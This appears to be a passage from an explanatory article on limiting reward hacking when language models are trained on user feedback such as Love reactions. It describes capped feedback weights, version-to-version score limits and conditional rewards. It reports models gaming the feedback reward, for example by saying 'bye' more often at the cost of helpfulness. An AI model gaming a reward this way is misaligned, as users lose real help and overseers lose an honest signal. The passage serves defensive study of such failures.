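Finally, a team can limit the weight of user feedback in the reward. In Meta's test of Love reactions, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4% while keeping about a third of the gain in hearts. But even at the lower weight, "bye" appeared almost three times as often as in the baseline. A cap therefore reduces the side effects without removing their cause, and a team has to test several weights to find the right one. OpenAI's experience also suggests that a team can't judge the weight of one signal alone, since several changes together may weaken the reward that was keeping the model honest.

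Nie and colleagues instead limit how far each new version may go in raising its reward model score. They treat a reward model scoring the new version higher more than 65% of the time as a warning, a threshold based on a handful of releases and one clear failure. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn the reward only when the user was ready to leave. They have not yet tested this.
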